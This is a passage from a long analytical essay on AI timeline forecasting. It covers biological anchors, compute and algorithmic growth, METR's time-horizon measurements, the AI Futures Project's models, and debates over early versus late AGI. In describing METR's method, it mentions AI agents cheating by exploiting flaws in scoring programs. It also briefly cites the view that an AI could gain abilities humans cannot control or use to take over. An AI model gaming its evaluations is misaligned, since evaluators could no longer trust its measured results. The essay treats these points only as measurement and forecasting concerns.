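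Yudkowsky gave two earlier examples of such estimates. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computation one brain performs and concluded that AI would match it between 2010 and 2020. Moravec had left out the computation needed for training. Years later somebody proposed the computation of all of evolution as the target, and Yudkowsky dismissed that figure as absurdly large. He thought the method appealed to people because it let them make an estimate without having any idea how to design a mind. He expected AGI to come from some technique that the report's quantities would not apply to.

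Karnofsky replied that the report gives a soft upper bound on when AI will arrive. If brute-force training would work at some price, AI should arrive by about the time developers can pay that price, and a cleverer method would only make it arrive sooner. Cotra had made the same argument about other routes to transformative AI, although she treated her median as a central estimate after allowing for obstacles.

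An upper bound holds only if brute force would work, and Yudkowsky doubted this too. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. AI has since gone far past that level. But his prediction was about one architecture and the training techniques of the time, and developers have since added training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. His doubt is therefore much less convincing now, although nobody has run the exact experiment he described.

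Yudkowsky also pointed out that forecasters habitually put AI thirty years away, an observation he credited to the writer Charles Platt, and that a 2020 report with a median of 2050 fitted this pattern exactly. He suspected that the report's model had enough adjustable inputs to produce whatever date seemed reasonable. Karnofsky answered that past forecasts follow the pattern only loosely. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew people who had read the same report and concluded that AI was 15 years away or less.

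This answer shows that the report doesn't automatically produce a forecast of thirty years, but it partly supports the point about adjustable inputs. One reader commenting on *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the report, praised the same flexibility. Someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can raise the requirement and replace the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection. The reader concluded that everyone should derive a forecast from some version of the model. This flexibility makes the model useful for locating disagreements, but people who agree on the framework can still get very different dates from it, and biology supplies only one of the inputs they have to settle.

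### Requirements from scaling laws

In 2023 Epoch AI proposed the direct approach, a way to estimate the requirement without biology. It relies on scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors in predicting text shrink as its training computation grows. Some error will always remain, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The rest, the excess error, measures how easily an ideal judge could tell the model's writing from a human's.

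1. Suppose the excess is 0.01 per word, in natural-logarithm units. On average, each word of human writing then raises the judge's log odds that a human wrote it by 0.01.
2. To be confident at odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs a total of 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. This takes about 460 words.
3. If the excess falls to 0.001, the judge needs 4,600 words, roughly the length of a scientific paper. A model that can write a whole paper without giving itself away can presumably do much of the thinking that goes into one.
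4. If the excess shrinks in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.15, making it ten times smaller takes about five million times as much computation. If the power is −0.2, it takes 100,000 times as much.

Like the biological anchors, this method gives an upper bound, because AI could do valuable research long before its prose could fool a perfect judge. But it is unclear how long a text the model must imitate, and a research paper leaves out most of the failed experiments and discarded drafts behind it. The method also predicts less about current systems than about those of 2023, because trial-and-error training and longer reasoning improve a model's answers in ways that its error on ordinary text does not measure.

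Another way to set the compute requirement is to start from work that AI can already do. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson estimated that training an AI that could do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one that could readily do 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. In his model, the median time to close that gap is three years, partly because AI systems help with research. Closing it in three years requires effective compute to grow 21-fold a year.

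Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model that users can run with their own assumptions. One module converts effective compute into the automation of work, and another converts automation into economic output. Such models use an estimate of how much more computation is needed to get from partial to full automation, instead of an estimate of how much computation a brain represents. This estimate can be checked sooner because some automation has already happened, but how much more full automation will need is still a judgment.

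### What the forecasts got wrong

The blogger Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the assumptions of Cotra and Davidson with measurements from Epoch AI. The forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, probably because Cotra and the readers of her report expected spending to rise rapidly before 2025. It grew 10.7-fold a year, because the computation in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold (matching the forecast total by coincidence) and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient. Over six years, effective compute would grow about 2,200-fold at the forecast rate and 1.5 million-fold at the measured rate.

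The forecasts were close on spending and the price of computation, but they didn't account for longer training runs. About three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude, came from underestimating progress in algorithms, which the forecasters expected to improve by only 30% a year.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation was needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. By 2019 the same performance took 44 times less computation, a gain of about 70% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, reasoning that nobody could work on one directly, as thousands of researchers had on that benchmark. That adjustment accounts for about a third of the error in her estimate of algorithmic progress.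 The rest came from starting with the 70% figure. Alexander explains that progress looks slow on an easy task, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and can look ten times faster on a hard one.

The anchors themselves mattered much less. Alexander finds that removing all of them except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours or days hardly changes the forecast, because the anchors that require less computing power offset those that require more. He also argues that the horizon of seconds is now ruled out, since AI can already finish tasks that take people hours and AGI has not arrived. This confuses the length of a task with the report's horizon, which is how much experience the model needs for each lesson in training. A model that learned largely by predicting one word at a time can still complete an hour's work, which if anything makes the lower-compute anchors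 look more plausible than they did in 2020.

According to Alexander, when a researcher named John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the model's date for AGI moved to 2030. Faster growth alone moved the date from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox had also concluded that 2024 systems could already automate around 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the requirement for full automation by almost four orders of magnitude.

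At the time, a blogger called nostalgebraist complained that the seemingly elaborate model depended on one or two inputs, and noted in passing that little work had gone into the one for algorithms. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved. Alexander thinks both were right. The report seemed very cautious about the computing power required, spreading the median requirements over thirteen orders of magnitude, but it used fixed growth rates to turn them into dates. As a result, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now consider about as likely as not.

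However, it is too early to say that the report's date was twenty years too late. The report predicted when developers would be able to afford AI with the impact of an Industrial Revolution. The earlier dates that now seem more plausible are also forecasts, often of a less demanding event. The data already show the report's mistake about algorithms, but can't yet show whether its date was wrong.

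### Chips, power and money after 2026

The growth figures give rough dates for the anchors. The first model in Epoch AI's dataset to use more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since mid-2020, its training compute was equivalent to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, already above the median for the lifetime anchor. Another 22 months of growth at 10.7-fold a year would bring the largest training runs to the equivalent of about 10^30 FLOP by the end of 2026. The table shows when they would then reach the other medians.

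| Anchor | 10.7-fold growth continues | Growth slows to 3.6-fold from 2027 | 10.7-fold to the end of 2030, then doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2028 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2029 | 2032 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2031 | 2035 | 2032 |
| Long horizon | 2033 | 2039 | 2040 |
| Evolution | 2037 | 2046 | 2053 |

These are dates when the computation would be available, and each anchor is a wide distribution around its median. Still, the gap between the short-horizon and evolution anchors is nine years if fast growth continues and 25 if it lasts only until 2030. A slowdown after 2030 therefore matters little to someone who thinks AI needs about as much computation as a medium-horizon anchor suggests, but much more to someone who expects it to need more.

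Cost is the clearest reason to expect growth in computing power to slow. Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and that producing computing power much faster would require dramatic economic changes. If that spending doubled every year, it would reach $16 trillion in 2030, about half of what the United States economy now produces. Investors would have to expect enormous revenues before spending that much. Epoch AI (2026) found that AI companies were earning tens of billions of dollars a year in total in 2025, while single data centres cost comparable amounts.

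Electricity imposes a similar limit. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's data centres have the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, including cooling, the data centres draw nearly two gigawatts, about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. If OpenAI increased its computing power 3.6-fold a year for five years, and the electricity needed for each unit of computation fell by 30% a year, it would need around 170 gigawatts, more than a third of average American electricity use. Chip efficiency would have to improve far faster than this to stop electricity use from growing.

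The supply of chips was still growing quickly in autumn 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the gain came from more powerful chips. A single quarter at one supplier is weak evidence about chip supply in 2030.

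Training runs can also grow faster than the world's stock of chips. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI, so leading developers could take a larger share of it. They could also devote more of what they have to one model, or train it for longer. The first two sources of growth end when the share nears 100%, and the third ends when a run takes so long that a competitor who starts later with better algorithms finishes first. Developers faced a similar limit with reasoning models, which they train by trial and error to work through problems before answering. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could not keep increasing this training at the same rate.

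If spending levels off around 2030, cheaper chips and better algorithms could still increase effective compute. With chip prices halving every two and a half years and algorithms improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow about fourfold a year. If algorithms improved by only 30% a year, as the 2020 report assumed, it would grow 1.7-fold a year. Algorithmic progress could slow to that rate because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also need chips. Forecasts of effective compute after 2030 therefore depend heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which forecasters have already misjudged once.

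The amount of computing power required remains the other large unknown, and forecasters have largely stopped estimating it from biology. The AI Futures Project now estimates the effective compute needed for an automated coder from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to give up all its human programmers.

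## Forecasts from the length of tasks AI can finish

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its chart of time horizons against release dates is now one of the best-known arguments that human-level AI is close. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as unrealistic, but notes that a Google DeepMind engineer thought the benchmark had introduced many people to the idea that AI matters.

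### How METR measures a time horizon

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled people, with about five years of experience on average, attempt each task as fast as they can. Its length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours has a length of two hours.
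2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's curve as

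log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t. A more capable AI has a higher α. Each time t doubles, the odds of success shrink by the same factor, which depends on β. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted when it came out. The longer of these is about two and a half doublings of the shorter, and the odds fall from 4 to 1 to even, so each doubling divides them by about 1.8.

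A horizon measures how hard tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% success rate is an average, and the chance of success varies from task to task. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

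### From seven months to under four

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and METR found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth then seemed to speed up. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. These drops came largely from the change in tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

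In METR's latest results, published on November 20, 2026, horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, had already reported growth at that rate but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once trial-and-error training took up a sizable share of developers' computing power. METR's November estimate doesn't show that slowdown yet.

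### Extending the trend

To get a date from this trend, a forecaster has to choose a task length and calculate when horizons will reach it. One common choice is a working year of 2,000 hours. That is 74 times 27 hours, or about 6.2 doublings, which would take about 22 months at 3.6 months each, or about 43 months at the older rate of seven months each. The table applies the same calculation to other task lengths, starting from November 2026.

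| Length of task | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 0.6 | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| Forty-year career (80,000 hours) | 11.5 | May 2030 | August 2033 |

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, extends METR's trend in the same way to tasks that take a working year. It calls the resulting dates extrapolations, not forecasts of when AI will replace products.

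METR's measurements do not show which of these lengths, if any, corresponds to human-level AI. METR counts work as one long task only if people can't easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. If most of a year's work divides into pieces of a month or less, an AI with a one-month horizon could do it. But if a job depends on years of experience at a particular company, even a career-long horizon on self-contained tasks might not be enough. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, people can disagree widely about the required length and still get fairly similar dates, because requiring tasks ten times as long adds 12 months at the current rate and 23 months at the older one.

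Steady doubling may not mean steady progress, however. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI capability has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does, so whether AI is improving "exponentially" depends on what we measure. For example, Nguyen and Fithian took METR's data and replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of task length with a flexible curve. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between 27 and 2,000 hours, the curve could have another flat stretch, which AI would cross quickly, or a steep one, which would take longer.

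### Too few long tasks

METR's revised task set of January 2026 has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she joined METR, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

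The new tasks extend the range but make recent results harder to compare with older ones. If Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the best public models should have reached roughly 70 hours by late November, but they reached 27. Cotra had guessed that they would pass 100 hours by the end of the year on METR's kind of software task. Perhaps the new tasks are harder for AI than older ones of the same length, or the 12-hour estimate was too high. Starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval, the same calculation gives just over 30 hours.

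The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current growth rate that would change an extrapolated date by only about four months.

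ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the long tasks would take a typical professional longer than it estimated, and horizons would have grown faster than it reported.

### Success rates above 50%

An AI that succeeds half the time is useful if someone can easily check its work and run it again. A programmer with good automatic tests can do this, but an employer who can't tell a good result from a bad one needs a more reliable AI.

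If current models have the same ratio between their 50% and 80% horizons as GPT-5, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of about five hours at 80%. Models would then reach a horizon of one working year at 80% success in mid-2029, nine months later than the October 2028 date for 50%. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% success gives the same model a horizon of only about six minutes, and models would not reach a one-working-year horizon at 99% until early 2031.

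METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the results. It expects them to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If so, requiring higher reliability delays the date when AI can finish tasks of a given length by a fixed amount, but doesn't change how fast that length grows.

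### Software tests and ordinary work

METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do every job. The people it times are new to each project, so they take longer than an experienced employee would. The tasks cover few kinds of work. They are also cleaner than most jobs, which involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when their work was judged as a whole instead of by an automatic test.

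METR found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Results can differ even within machine learning. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate set of machine-learning problems, estimates a horizon of about 38 hours for Opus 4.6, three times METR's estimate, and finds that horizons double every 4.8 months.

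METR's November report also covered work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

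Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had reported how agents perform on the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the process of running a trained model. The 46% success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours.

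Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds larger gaps at 80% success. For the same models, he estimates that horizons based on METR's trend are 33 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. For the most advanced models on September 1, he estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours from METR's trend and about 12 minutes at OpenAI, a 133-fold difference.

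At a doubling time of 3.6 months, closing a 133-fold gap takes about 25 months. So if AI improves as fast at real research as at METR's tasks, Naam's figures push the extrapolated dates back about two years. But he also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. If that continues, the delay could be much longer.

His comparison has some weaknesses. The longer horizons are Naam's estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rather than direct measurements by METR. He also lists an objection he received, that real work includes some tasks nobody can complete. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an AI has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so even an excellent worker could have a very short 80% horizon. A fair comparison would time people on the same work and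 record how often they fail. The OpenAI results are good evidence that AI is less capable at real research than METR's horizons suggest, but four months of data from one company are weak evidence that it is also improving more slowly.

### From task length to an automated coder

The timeline model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 used METR's trend to forecast a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the automated coder. One of its curves was superexponential, with each doubling of task length taking 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters argued that going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one day to two. They also reasoned that an AI able to do everything people can do would have no limit on task length, so its horizon must eventually become infinite.

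This curve does become infinite within a finite time. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit within 3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months. Starting from 27 hours, horizons reach a working year in 17 months and a forty-year career in 25 months. With a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, they would take 22 and 41 months.

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model, objecting that the starting horizon hardly affected the superexponential forecast. With today's figures, starting from one second instead of 27 hours would delay a horizon of one working year only from 17 months to 33. With steady doubling, the same change would delay it from 22 months to 82. Titotal also argued that the curve fitted past data badly, and that a graph the forecasters had published did not show the curve their model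 used.

Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that titotal had found some real mistakes, said they would fix most of them, and paid a $500 bounty. They still thought the model was right to conclude that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and they defended publishing a model at that stage of development.

The objection about the starting point is hard to answer, because if AI's current ability barely affects the forecast, the assumed 10% determines almost all of it. METR's data up to March 2025 also favoured a steady exponential over a hyperbolic curve, which likewise becomes infinite at a fixed date. When GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a reader of tdo's post pointed out that the superexponential curve in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of 2025. Growth has sped up since 2024, which fits a superexponential curve, but a one-time improvement in training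 methods could have the same effect, so the data do not yet show whether doubling times will keep getting shorter.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier model in December 2025. It predicted full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. It produces a date in three steps:

1. The forecaster estimates how fast horizons are doubling now, whether the doublings will get shorter, and what 80% horizon an automated coder needs.
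2. The model converts that horizon into a required amount of effective compute.
3. It then projects effective compute from the supply of chips, the number of human researchers and the help they get from AI. The automated coder arrives when effective compute reaches the requirement.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project updated these inputs after METR revised its tasks and measured new models.

| | Before | April 2026 |
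|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time | 5.5 months | 4 months |
| Lifland's estimate of the doubling time | 5.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 80% horizon Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder needs | 3 years | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland's median date for an automated coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |

The new doubling times follow fairly directly from METR's data, but the data can't show which required horizon is right. Kokotajlo lowered his from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

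By August the forecasters had become more critical of their own method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call its weaknesses "huge", because it is unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and because people disagree strongly about superexponential growth. The forecasters added two other ways to set the requirement, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers).

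A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift from an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder's arrival in spring 2028. The result depends heavily on current uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, while the average of 4 that Anthropic employees reported in an April survey moves it to autumn 2027.

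Kokotajlo was struck that the time-horizon, revenue and uplift methods gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but he chose the inputs for all three, and the forecasters acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The November update came after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast the superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone than the automated coder:

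| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

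The last method keeps only simulations that were very unlikely under the model before METR's report. If the simulations must also match a smaller speed-up in May, the forecast date is later, because this implies slower growth. The methods also share much of their evidence, so their broad agreement on 2027 supports that date less than it seems to.

None of the first three methods extrapolates task length. The forecasters now rely mainly on evidence about how well AI does research and how much it speeds up researchers' work. Outsiders can't fully check the most important part of that evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

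## The disputed premises behind early and late dates

People can accept the same measurements and still give dates more than ten years apart, because they disagree about how far skills in one kind of work carry over to others and about what limits research and economic growth. METR's estimate that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. When Patel published Erdil's conversation with Kokotajlo three weeks later, Erdil's median date for full automation was still 2040.

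### The case for a few years

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, bases his argument on scaling laws, which he says predict an exponential increase in general cognitive abilities as computing power grows. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote in June that more than a decade of evidence supported these laws. He said AI could hardly program at all four years earlier and now produces most of the leading developers' software, with similar gains in fields such as biology, finance and law. He thinks another year or two on this path would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", even if AI doesn't improve itself, as long as the trend continues and keeps covering every field. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, and he called for a slower pace.

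Kokotajlo's argument depends on AI research being automated. He told Patel that AI companies are close to automating it completely, and are slightly more likely than not to do so in 2027. Progress would then probably accelerate a lot. Today's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person does to learn something, would "melt away relatively quickly", leaving AI that outdoes top experts at virtually everything. Kokotajlo can therefore accept that there are many things AI can't do yet, as long as it can do AI research.

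Either argument can fail without refuting the other. If companies automate their research but progress barely speeds up, Kokotajlo is wrong, while Amodei's argument from scaling is unaffected. If more computing power stops producing broader abilities, Amodei's argument fails, but automated researchers might still find a better method.

### The case for a decade or more

Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who used to run Epoch AI, told Patel in 2025 that AGI would take another three decades. At the time, they were launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They argued that even reasoning models lacked the kind of intelligence that animals have. This is a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that algebra is easier for machines than walking across a crowded room. Evolution shaped perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years but had very little time to shape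 mathematical ability, so success at mathematics may be weak evidence of how much remains to be done.

They also doubted that AI research could advance much faster than everything else. Besiroglu said that calling the change an "intelligence explosion" was like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines mattered, but so did the changes in farming, transport, finance and law that happened alongside them. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has since shortened his expected wait from about thirty years to about fourteen, assuming that AGI in the 2025 interview meant roughly the same as full automation does now.

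The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades. They distinguish inventing new methods from turning them into products, and both from the slower process of getting people to use them. Methods may improve very fast, but the later stages depend on how quickly organisations and laws change, and dangerous uses have to wait for evidence that they are safe.

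Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly forecasting AI's effects. They could agree with Amodei about what AI will be able to do in a laboratory in 2028 and still expect most workplaces to look familiar. They also disagree with Erdil and Besiroglu, who expect explosive economic growth once AI can do all work. A person could accept either argument for late dates and reject the other.

### Whether skill at mathematics and code carries over

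Mathematics provides striking evidence of fast progress. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

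Progress has been fastest in the parts of mathematics where a computer can check the answer. Patel quotes Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI systems can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, yet he told his co-host that AIs are still worse than humans at almost everything and that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job.

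A gap like this does not by itself support a late date. METR found that time horizons in other kinds of work are often much shorter than in programming but have grown at similar rates. If they keep growing tenfold a year, a field where horizons are 100 times shorter is two years behind programming, and one where they are 10,000 times shorter is four years behind. The delay would last decades only if other abilities improved much more slowly or depended on something current training methods don't provide.

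Learning on the job, the weakness Patel emphasises, is the best candidate for an ability that AI models lack. A new employee improves over months by noticing what annoys a client or which of a company's written rules nobody follows. If models can't do this only because they had too few training examples, AI companies can collect more. If a model has to keep learning after its training ends, developers may need a new method, and the trend in existing abilities does not show when they will find it.

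Machines' poor physical skill is a weaker reason to expect a long delay than it was in 2025. Erdil now predicts that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam and control robots that do simple chores at roughly human speed. Yet his median is 2040, so he does not seem to be relying on machines staying clumsy. Christiano told Patel that an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that humans would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. If he is right, poor physical skill could delay HLMI, which covers every task, without delaying AI that is capable of taking over.

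Patel's main reply is that skills don't have to carry over directly. An AI that is unusually good at machine-learning research could find better ways of training AI in general. He imagines such systems making as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Past discoveries have spread this way. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also worked for generating text and images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the same training now helps in many other fields.

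Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that someone has to define a score before anyone can improve it. She thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into scores that a model can't cheat. Patel suggested several measures, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on texts written before 1700 could work out general relativity.

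His answer works well for text prediction, where developers train the model to improve the score itself, but less well for the video games. A company could train a model on thousands of games until no new one was really unfamiliar, which would raise the score without making the model a better learner. Wu's objection therefore makes it uncertain how much automated research would help with the abilities that are hardest to score, which are the ones still missing.

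A fair test would put an AI into several unfamiliar jobs for three months each, give it the instructions and feedback a new employee gets, and not let engineers retrain it. If its work improved about as much as a person's, learning on the job would no longer be a separate obstacle. If AI kept getting better at mathematics and programming through 2028 while its results in these other jobs hardly changed, Erdil and Besiroglu's original argument would look much stronger.

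### Whether AI can speed up its own development

In August 2025, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from METR, suggested that AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade if trends held. A year later, AI companies were reporting that agents already did a substantial part of their research. According to Patel's essay, Anthropic found that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, daily use of coding agents among the heaviest-using tenth of researchers rose from about $1,000 at the beginning of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August.

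These figures measure how much researchers use AI, which could rise without speeding up research. METR measured the pace of Anthropic's progress by tracking the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

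Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. Only the first explanation weakens the case that progress has doubled.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to speed up individual researchers to double a company's overall progress:

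1. Effective compute grows through more training computation and better software. Since AI mainly speeds up the software part, software progress has to become more than twice as fast for the total to double. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so the rate of software progress grows with the square root of labour. To make it two to three times as fast, AI has to speed up researchers' work four to nine times.
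3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each further discovery takes more work. Keeping up the faster pace therefore needs a speed-up that continues to grow. Cotra's rough estimate for today is about ten times.

She compares this to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside the company. This would help much more than hiring nine extra people for each researcher, because large teams lose time coordinating.

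The low and high ends of METR's range lead to very different conclusions about how much AI is helping researchers. The table applies the first two steps to that range, using Epoch AI's growth rates of 3.6-fold a year for training compute and 3.0-fold a year for algorithms. The calculation assumes that AI caused all of the acceleration and that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute.

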